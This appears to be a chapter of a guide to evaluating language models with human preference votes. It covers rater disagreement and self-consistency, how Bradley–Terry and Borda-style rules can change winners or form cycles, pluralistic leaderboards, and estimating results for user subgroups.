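The calculation assumes that people judge the responses afresh the second time. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, and people whose tastes have changed will look inconsistent. The evaluator should also swap the positions of the two responses for the second vote, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise appear to have a firm preference.

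Raters who vote the same way twice may still be mistaken. A rater who doesn't know the tax rules, for example, will probably miss the same error both times. Raters can also interpret the question differently. If the form asks which response is more "helpful", one person may look for information, another for comfort and a third for something to do next. They will all repeat their votes, but a clearer question would remove some of their disagreement. To find such cases, the evaluator has to check the facts and ask raters how they understood the task.

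### Why raters split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how common disagreement is in practice. They used two collections of judgements that included every rater's individual vote, mostly about responses to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of one point between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

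A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter definition, which requires a significant preference on each side, the figures were 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how often the raters differed.

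Rating error could account for some of this. If four raters all want the same thing but each makes a mistake on one vote in ten, they will still disagree on 34% of pairs. But occasional mistakes can't explain such low kappas. Suppose everyone shares the same preferences, each version is better in half the pairs, and each rater picks the wrong response with probability e. Kappa is then (1 − 2e)², so a kappa of 0.268 implies an error rate of about 24%, and 0.389 implies about 19%. This calculation is rough because it ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Raters would have to be very careless to make that many mistakes when one response is clearly better, though such error rates are quite possible when the responses are nearly equal.

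Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
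| How technical the explanation is | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements they studied involve individual preferences or unclear requests, not just mistakes. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53. Another user told the models to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the software, while the other displayed a command prompt as the server would. Reasonable people could choose either response in both examples. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models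 and AI judges tend to pick a clear winner on such pairs.

The categories are sensible, but the percentages are uncertain because even the researchers who defined the categories often disagreed about why raters disagreed. They drew up the list from 100 diverging pairs in each collection, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the complete sets of causes had to match. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62.

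A difference in length also doesn't show that length decided the votes. Many pairs on which raters agree differ in length too, and the researchers coded only the disputed ones. They had no repeat votes either, so they couldn't check whether someone who chose the 53-word answer would choose it again. Their evidence makes it likely that much of the disagreement comes from taste, but it doesn't establish how much.

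### How well votes can be predicted

Another approach is to predict votes. If people voted according to lasting tastes, most of their votes should be predictable from those tastes. Prolific predicted the winner with 66% accuracy from features of the conversations such as length, hedging, flattery and AI-scored quality, then tried hard to improve on that. An AI judge that compared both responses side by side, and in some trials was also given the rater's past reasoning, raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Models that sorted people into hidden classes with different preferences didn't raise it at all.

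Prolific then had an AI model explain a set of choices and turned the explanations into new features, such as whether a response commits to a recommendation. When an AI model scored the conversations for these features without being shown the outcomes, the predictions became 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model that wrote them had been shown the outcomes. Researchers who explain disputed votes after seeing them may also produce explanations that sound convincing but don't improve predictions.

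Most of the misses were on close pairs, where wavering and subtle tastes are both plausible explanations. Asking people to judge the same pairs again would help to separate the two. If every vote were a weighted coin toss that favored one response 66 to 34, people would repeat their choices about 55% of the time. If the misses instead came from tastes that the predictors didn't capture, people would repeat nearly all their choices. By June 2026 Prolific had planned such a study but not yet run it.

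Prolific also suspects that the 66% limit on accuracy is connected to the general impression that accounts for 65% of the variation in its ratings, but this is doubtful. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, while a share of variation starts at zero, so the two percentages aren't on the same scale and may be close by coincidence.

Raters were consistent in how they judged. Some usually preferred the same response on every dimension, while others preferred a response on only one or two dimensions and called the rest ties. Among 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, a person's pattern of judgement recurred on average 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Prolific sorted 2,386 people with at least five comparisons into five types. About 40% usually had a preference on only a few dimensions, and 27% usually preferred the same response on every dimension. The rest fell into three smaller groups,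 who gave particular weight to trust, often made trade-offs, or leaned towards substance.

A rater's history also helped predict whether that person would declare a tie. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction improved from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. The history did not help predict which response the person would choose. Some apparent disagreement may therefore come from raters who see the same small difference but differ on whether it is large enough to name a winner. An evaluator can check for this by counting pairs where raters chose opposite winners separately from pairs where some chose a winner and others declared a tie.

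### Raters who contradict themselves

Some datasets happen to include repeat ratings of the same reply by the same person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for them in PRISM, in which people talked to models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that uses a reward model.) They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. One person scored an ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One rater gave both 89 and 15 to a correct answer about whether people may bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find.

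Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which people have no real opinion but have to enter a score. They relate this to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues people gave almost random answers when asked again months later. Another 14 cases were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In four cases the rater had apparently misread the response or the task, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion.

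These examples show that people can contradict themselves sharply, but not how often they do, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores were far apart. The rest of the conversation may also have differed, which could have changed what the person wanted from the reply.

The paper's broader figures don't establish how much rating error there is. Its main text reports that when the same person rated responses to similar prompts, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). But a robustness check with the same similarity threshold reports such a difference in 55% of 43,933 pairs. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had the same response. In the others, the rater may have given different scores because one response was better.

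In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. However, the average ratings of those two requests differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a real difference in the wording. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

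Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. In the supporting simulation, which drew five raters at a time, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

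The bigger problem is how they measured consistency. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied, rather than using repeat ratings. By this measure, someone who thinks one privacy question is harmless and another is dangerous will look less consistent than someone who gives both a 90. The filter may therefore have removed people who were lenient or who made finer distinctions, and the 13-point shift may partly reflect a different standard of harm. An evaluator who removes unreliable raters should compare the results with and without them, and read some of the discarded votes if the win rate changes.

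Hidden repeats are a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that about 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items and preferably shown in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's reliability, so at a rate of 5% that person has to rate 300 to 400 items. If each rater judges only a few pairs, the evaluator can still combine everyone's repeats to estimate R.

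Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable vote may be worth recording, because someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference. They suggest excluding or giving less weight to scores they see no plausible basis for, such as very different scores for a greeting.

### When to reduce disagreement and when to keep it

Researchers differ on how to treat disagreement. Some assume that much of it is avoidable, so they write clearer guidelines, check the votes and remove bad ones. To reduce avoidable disagreement, Kraus and Kroll recommend a small trial, in which the evaluator reads the disagreements and asks whether the instructions caused them, followed by practice rounds and sessions short enough that raters don't tire. They don't claim that this removes most disagreement.

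The best evidence for careful selection comes from training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs of responses, mainly from public sources, and kept 26 million. For a smaller part of the data, an AI model drafted a guideline for each pair and noted how objective and how controversial the choice was. Human raters checked these notes and made the final decision. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they had an AI model run code to test it. AI models then used the human decisions as examples to label more pairs, and filtered the remaining millions without human help.

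A reward model that they trained on these data averaged 79.3 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in their comparison, which was almost nine times as large. It scored 75.1 against 64.4 on a test of recognizing correct answers, and 70.6 against 64.2 on a test of human preferences. So careful selection evidently helped, and more so for correctness than for preference. But the results don't show that the 14 million discarded pairs were mistakes. Stage two of the selection favored pairs that agreed with the models' existing judgements, and such a check can reject an unusual but sincere preference as easily as a careless vote.

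Fleisig (2026), in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, argues that developers can keep the disagreement among users and use it to make both training and evaluation work better for whole populations. Zhang and colleagues' findings support this, since a developer who treats a disagreement about length as rating error will adapt the model to one group and overlook the other.

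In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself), Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and argue that legitimate differences in judgement are worth preserving whether or not they improve a model, because they reflect different human values. They also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on this view. If a dataset contains only the majority's choice or an average score, nobody can later recover the individual votes. HelpSteer2 originally published only averages, and Zhang and colleagues could study disagreements between raters because they had access to the individual ratings.

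Xu and colleagues also point to courts, which issue one binding judgment by majority but record the dissenting opinions. A developer can likewise release one version and record who preferred the other and why. But a record of every vote also includes rating errors, and Xu and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably separate these from legitimate variation. Raters' explanations help with this but don't fully solve it.

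The better approach depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much they require raters to draw on their own background. The question of how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so if raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The same is true of whether code passes its tests or a summary states the correct notice period. For such tasks, better tools and a second check are more useful than a record of how opinions differed.

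Other tasks have fairly clear rules but allow some ambiguity. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 thought the sentence left the matter open, and one saw a contradiction. A guideline could settle whether "generally" covers electronics, but the 17 had an understandable reason for their answer. If a similar split occurs in a model evaluation, the evaluator can clarify the request and see how many people still disagree.

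People have to rely on their own tastes and values to judge a wedding speech, the tone of advice about a family quarrel or the amount of detail in an explanation, so individual votes are most worth keeping in these cases. Kraus and Kroll had 80 people judge whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. The participants had practiced the task and passed an attention check, but their agreement was still low, with an alpha of only 0.21. The questions were hard because Kraus and Kroll had deliberately chosen ones on which their two filters disagreed, but the result shows that trained, attentive people can still disagree widely.

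Stricter rules can also produce agreement that doesn't reflect what people think. Kraus and Kroll describe detailed rules that UCLA researchers wrote for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, if a company tells its raters always to prefer the shorter response, they will agree more often, but some users will still want longer explanations.

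It is therefore better to run the repeat test before tightening the instructions. If raters contradict themselves often under the old instructions and less often under the new ones, the new instructions have probably reduced error. If raters already repeated 95% of their choices under the old instructions but changed many of them under the new ones, the new instructions either corrected a shared misunderstanding or overruled the raters' preferences. The evaluator can ask the raters who changed their choices which it was.

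Many requests involve judgements of both fact and preference. When raters compare summaries of a tenancy agreement, for example, the evaluator can discard a vote that rests on a wrong figure. But if raters disagree over whether plain or legal language is better, the evaluator should keep the votes on both sides, along with each rater's identity code and any repeat votes.

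## Combining conflicting judgements into one verdict

After discarding votes based on mistakes, the evaluator still needs a voting rule to turn the remaining disagreement into a decision. Anyone who computes a win rate or a leaderboard score has already chosen one. Different rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so it matters what the usual rule assumes and what it does when that assumption is false.

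### What a single score assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each version a single score, so it in effect treats all the votes as the choices of one typical person who sometimes wavers. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, the model implies that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) states that votes fit the model if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers.

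A must therefore do at least as well against C as it does against B, and at least as well as B does against C. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that it holds for any model that derives win rates from differences between scores.

Users' combined votes can break the rule for odds even if each user follows it. Suppose half of the users pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, and therefore pick A over C almost 99% of the time. The other half choose at random. Together, users pick A over B in 70% of votes, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 74%. The Bradley–Terry model would predict 84% for the third figure, given the first two. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that an evaluator can't fix this by sorting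 users into groups and fitting a model to each, because the votes carry no group labels and a user may have cast only one vote.

The computer calculates scores whether or not the assumption is true, setting them so that each version's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A version with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so if all pairs have equally many votes, the scores rank the versions by average win rate. The scores do not show which rivals a version beat. The evaluator can compare the predicted and actual win rates for each pair to see how much the scores leave out.

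### A cycle of releases

Suppose a model has three equally large groups of users. One group ranks version A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the last ranks C over A over B. The current version is C. The developer tests B against C, then A against B, then C against A, and releases the winner each time.

| Release | Users who rank A, B, C | Users who rank B, C, A | Users who rank C, A, B | Vote for the change |
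|---|---|---|---|---|
| From C to B | Third choice to second | Second to first | First to third | 67% |
| From B to A | Second to first | First to third | Third to second | 67% |
| From A to C | First to third | Third to second | Second to first | 67% |

After three "improvements", each preferred by a two-thirds majority, users return to the version they started with. At each step, two groups get a version they rank one place higher, and the third group goes from its first choice to its last. This happens even though every user has a sensible, consistent ranking.

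A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor would not notice this. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to about 120 points on the leaderboard scale, so after the first two releases A seems to be 241 points ahead of C. That lead implies that A would win 80% of votes against C, but A would win only 33%. If the developer collects equally many votes on all three pairs, the fit gives all three versions the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. That prediction is also wrong for every pair, but it doesn't suggest progress.

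Most users may prefer answer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A single person can also have circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Someone might prefer A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is friendlier.

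The example shows that a cycle is possible, but not how often one occurs. Majority votes can't form a cycle if versions differ in only one respect, such as length, and each user likes a version less the further it is from their ideal. With three such versions, the middle one is nobody's last choice, whereas in the example's cycle each version is the last choice of a third of users. This guarantee doesn't hold for a release that changes length, tone and caution at once. A developer can guard against cycles with little extra effort by testing each candidate against several earlier releases as well as the current one.

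### How a rival can change the winner

Now suppose 60% of users rank A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows each version's share of votes against the others.

| Version | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, and A also beats C, but B has the higher average win rate. With equally many votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 53 points ahead of A and predicts that B would win 58% of votes against A, when it actually wins 40%. Removing C reverses the order and puts A 70 points ahead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

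*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people differ in ways the data don't record, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating another option. The proof assumes unlimited votes and an evaluator who picks pairs uniformly at random. The result applies to reward models as well as leaderboards, because developers usually train reward models with the same formula.

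In the Borda count for elections, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. With 100 users in the example, A earns 120 points, B earns 140 and C earns 40. Dividing these totals by 200, the most points a version could earn, gives the averages in the table.

One can defend B's victory. The 40% who like B best rank C between B and A, while the 60% rank A directly above B. Perhaps this gap shows that the minority would lose more from A than the majority would lose from B. But the gap may depend more on C than on how strongly anyone feels. If the developer had tested two more weak versions that the minority happened to rank between B and A, B's lead would have grown without any user preferring B more strongly.

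The condition about random pairs matters too. If A and B meet ten times as often as each other pair, their direct contest has more weight in the fit, which puts A about 54 points ahead. The experiments in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) used unevenly chosen pairs, mostly taken from a model's own predictions, and the fitted order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. If some pairs have no votes, the two orders can differ even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is true, according to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024). An evaluator can correct for uneven pairing by giving more weight to votes on rare pairs, as Chatbot Arena's published method does.

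A model's rank on a real leaderboard can also depend on which other models are included. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models, leaving out one family at a time, such as all the Claude models, and checking whether the order of the rest changed. Some models moved by up to four places. Using fewer votes also changes the order slightly, so the researchers compared these results with removing equal numbers of votes at random. Random removal accounted for only part of the movement, and the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models by more than random removal could.

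Four places in the ranking can be a small difference in score when many models are close together. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has over five million votes, which reduces the random variation in rank, but the variation that depends on which rivals are included would remain. A developer can run the same test on its own results by leaving out each competitor in turn and checking whether the new version still ranks above the old one.

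### How much people care

Pairwise votes show which version people prefer, but not how much they would gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

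Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Customers then gain 3.2 points on average. If the minority gained only 2 points, customers would lose 0.4 points on average. In both cases the vote would be 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, so the evaluator could not tell from the votes which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited votes on every pair.

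They also prove that the fitted order does match average benefit if the differences between users act like random noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. This may be roughly true when tastes vary a little on everything. It is false for the grant, where the people who differ from the average all differ by a lot and in the same direction.

Repeated votes from each person can help if people choose more consistently when they care more. Suppose 70% of users pick the new version three times out of four, while the other 30% pick it one time in 50. The new version wins 53% of the votes. But on the leaderboard scale, the first group puts it 191 points ahead and the second puts it 676 points behind, so on average it is 69 points behind. With only one vote per person, an evaluator would see that the new version won 53% of the votes but couldn't calculate each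 group's score.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison on the same task to rank models by average benefit. If Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between any two models, the number of repeats has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and they give methods that achieve this. Each time Δ halves, these methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats per person. Estimating each person's preference and averaging the estimates, which is the obvious method, requires the number of repeats to grow at least as fast as 1/Δ², so it at least quadruples when Δ halves. One of the better methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average, however small Δ is.

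These results depend on repeat votes being independent and on equally consistent voters having equally strong preferences. The second assumption is hard to accept for matters of taste. A person may choose the shorter reply every time and hardly care, while someone choosing between two pieces of medical advice may waver because the decision matters. Repeat votes are still good evidence of who has a firm preference, but the evaluator needs other evidence, such as what people do with the reply, to judge what is at stake for them.

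### Why no rule avoids every problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such difficulties are unavoidable. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings, from two or more people, into one collective ranking of three or more options. No such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking also has X above Y.
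- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one.

The Borda count fails the second condition because removing C changed the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair satisfy all three conditions but can form a cycle, in which case they produce no ranking. Lambert cites Arrow's theorem among the limits of utility theory, which developers rely on when they train a model with a single reward score.

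The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two versions, where a simple majority vote meets every condition. But a developer who makes a series of such choices is choosing among three or more versions, so the theorem applies again, as the cycle of releases shows. The theorem also doesn't rule out averaging people's benefits, because it covers only rules that work from rankings. But an evaluator would have to measure those benefits on a scale that means the same for everyone.

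### A leaderboard for users who disagree

Most people who consult a leaderboard try a few models near the top and keep the one they like. Whether the top few include a model that suits them matters more to them than which model comes first. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation and shows that we can't tell from pairwise results whether a leaderboard serves its users well.

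One example compares two populations that choose among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model in every pair wins 60% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard ranks the models from a to f. Everyone in the second population has their favorite among the top three, but in the first, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least.

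The remedy also differs, because putting f in the top three would give those 40% of the first population their favorite model, while everyone in the second population ranks f fourth. An evaluator could tell the populations apart by asking each person to compare f with a and then with b. In the first population, 40% would choose f both times, and in the second nobody would. If each person made only one of these comparisons, the totals would be the same for both populations.

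Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model in the set. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on are all locally stable sets. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users prefer f to all of them, and the limit for three models is 33%. The ratio of these percentages, 1.2, shows how far the set is from stability. A set passes if its ratio is at most 1.

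The limit is 50% for a top two and 100% for a top one, so any model passes the test for first place. Local stability can therefore help a company choose which models to offer together, but not which single version to make the default.

The algorithm fills the k places in rounds:

1. It finds a lottery, a random choice among small sets of models, that is approximately stable on average for the users it still has to satisfy.
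2. It picks one of these sets. A user counts as satisfied if their favorite in this set is at least as good as their favorite in a random draw from the lottery at least a quarter of the time.
3. It sets aside the satisfied users and repeats the process for the rest with about half as many places.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied. In round t there are about k/2^t places, and at most (1/4)^(t−1) of all users are still waiting. Of those, the share who count as satisfied and still prefer a given outside model is at most 4 divided by the number of places. Adding up the rounds gives

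(8/k) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 16/k

The guarantee is therefore about 16 times weaker than local stability, and slightly weaker again after allowing for sampling error. To get a full ranking, the researchers join sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, which makes the guarantee another four times weaker. Since no share of users can exceed 100%, the guarantee rules out nothing for a set of up to 16 models, or for the top 64 places of a ranking. For the short lists that people read, the support for the method comes from experiments.

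The method also needs more comparisons from each user. The number grows roughly in proportion to k, and the algorithm has to choose each pair based on earlier answers. In one simulated run with 20 models, the method that joins sets used 39,080 users, who typically made 24 comparisons each and at most 95. A simpler method, which adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee, used 74,150 users, who made a median of five comparisons each and at most 45. Visitors to Chatbot Arena had cast fewer than three votes each on average by January 2024.

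Because the algorithms choose which pairs of models to compare, Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run them on votes LMArena had already collected. They simulated a population from a 2025 release of about 140,000 votes. They took the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories, fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking within each category, and created users whose rankings varied around these. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry leaderboard failed the test for its top four and top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with wide variation it passed at every length. Both new methods passed at every length and level of variation.

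The paper's lists of top models suggest where the failures came from. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the two largest categories, which represent 17% and 13% of the simulated users, but sixth overall. Together, these categories represent 30% of users, which is above the limits for a top five (20%) and a top four (25%) but below the limit for a top three (33%). In sample runs, the new methods moved the preview to second or third place when users stayed close to their category's ranking, and to fifth when they varied moderately from it.

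However, models these users rated highly still led the overall ranking. The second-best model in the largest category was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, and the second-best in the other category ranked second overall. A slight preference for an earlier version of the winning model counts the same under local stability as the situation of the 40% who found only their least favorite models. The result is a failure by the paper's definition, but the test doesn't show that many LMArena users lack a model they like.

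The simulation also assumes that each user belongs to one category, has a fixed ranking and never makes a rating error. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can change with the prompt. Someone who wants both code and stories may need two models, and a label such as "best for coding" would help more than a different overall ranking. An evaluator needs votes from real subgroups to tell whether they differ enough to matter.

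### What each rule values

Suppose, unrealistically, that an evaluator could measure each group's satisfaction with three versions of a model on a scale from 0 to 100 that means the same for everyone.

| Group | Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 55% | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Office workers | 35% | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Retirees | 10% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average | | 58.5 | 72 | 60 |

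A defensible rule exists for each of the three versions.

| Rule | Choice | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in each pair | A | Each person counts once, however much they gain or lose |
| Highest average satisfaction | B | One person's gain can make up for another's loss |
| Highest average win rate (Borda) | B | Each rival that a version beats counts equally |
| Best result for the worst-off group | C | The group that fares worst comes first, whatever its size |
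| Two versions for users to choose from | A and B | People with different tastes need not share a version |
| Reported distribution | None | Whoever reads the results should decide |

Majority rule is easy to explain, and nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more than others. In the example, though, office workers lose 60 points so that students can gain 10. Average satisfaction accounts for the size of these losses, but it leaves retirees with a score of 20. It also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

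The average win rate is a compromise that few evaluators choose on purpose. It gives some weight to minorities who rank a version very low, as the example with rivals showed, but that weight depends on which other versions happen to be in the test. Its main advantage is that it works with one vote per person and needs no measure of satisfaction.

The worst-off rule protects retirees but lowers the average score by 12 points. It suits features where a bad result does serious harm, such as medical advice. For matters of style, it can give one small group a veto, and the result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If a few retirees dislike every version equally, putting them in their own group would give every version the same lowest group score, and the rule could not choose between them. Small groups also have noisy results, so the version with the highest minimum score may have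 come out ahead by chance.

Offering A and B together raises average satisfaction to 79.5 if people find the version that suits them, but retirees would still be at 40. If the developer cares more about retirees, B and C are the better pair, with an average of 76 and nobody below 60. Either pair takes more work to test and maintain, and many people never change a default setting.

An evaluator can also report how opinion is distributed and leave the decision to someone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one variant, differences between responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 when the two sets were combined. The drop correctly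 indicates that raters were applying different standards. But the method estimates the range without knowing who cast each vote, so it depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as a bell curve. Someone also still has to choose a version. The researchers suggest using the low end of each range, but adopting this cautious rule is itself a value judgement.

### The case for a single ranking

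There are good reasons to publish one ranking anyway. A company with one default model needs one answer, and most people won't study 20 leaderboards before they pick a chatbot. With many rankings, every developer can advertise the one it wins. Splitting the votes also makes each result less certain, since a tenth of the votes gives a standard error about three times as large. The choice of rule causes trouble mainly when models are close, because every sensible rule will usually rank a much better model higher. Haghtalab and colleagues themselves keep a single leaderboard and change only how they compute it.

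These are reasons to have one ranking, but they don't favor the average win rate over other rules. An evaluator can choose the rule, the criterion and the target users before the vote, and publish the direct results for each pair next to the ranking. Readers can then easily check whether the choice of rule mattered. If the new version beats every recent version head to head, has the highest average win rate, and still has it when any one rival is left out, these rules agree and the ranking is a fair summary of the votes, though a minority may still prefer the old version. If the rules disagree, readers need to know. In the example with rivals, the evaluator could report that A wins the direct vote by 60 to 40, that B has the higher average, and that A is the last choice of 40% of users.

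## Checking whether an overall ranking holds for different groups

If 40% of users put the winning version last, the developer needs to know who they are. They may be spread evenly over every kind of customer, or nearly all of them may write in Portuguese. In the second case, the developer can look for a fault in the Portuguese replies or keep the old version for those users. To find out, the evaluator divides the votes by language, age, task or another recorded trait and checks whether the new version still wins in each group. But small groups give erratic results, so in almost any set of votes the ranking will seem to change for at least one group.

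### Choosing groups and estimating each one

It is best to name the subgroups before seeing the votes, and to test only those where a different result would change the decision. Suppose a test has a 1 in 20 chance of raising a false alarm for each group where nothing is wrong. Across 22 such groups, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about two in three. Someone who searches freely through combinations, such as men under 35 who ask about cooking, will nearly always find something surprising. A surprising result is a good reason to collect new votes from that group, but the old votes can't confirm it.

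Each group also needs enough votes. With 100 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points, so a group's 45% isn't clearly different from an overall 52%. A developer comparing two versions has to estimate only one win rate per group, while a leaderboard of 28 models requires estimating 27 differences in score from the same number of votes.

An evaluator could estimate each group separately, which makes small groups erratic, or give every group the overall result, which hides all differences. Partial pooling is a compromise:

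group estimate = overall win rate + w × (group's own win rate − overall win rate)

w = t²/(t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own win rate, and t is how far the groups' true win rates typically lie from the overall one. The evaluator also estimates t from the votes, by checking how much more the groups' win rates vary than they would from sampling error alone. If they vary no more than that, t is close to zero and every group gets the overall win rate.

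In the table, a group prefers the new version in 40% of its votes, while the overall win rate is 55% and t is 5 points.

| Votes in the group | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 0.34 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.68 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.91 | 41% |

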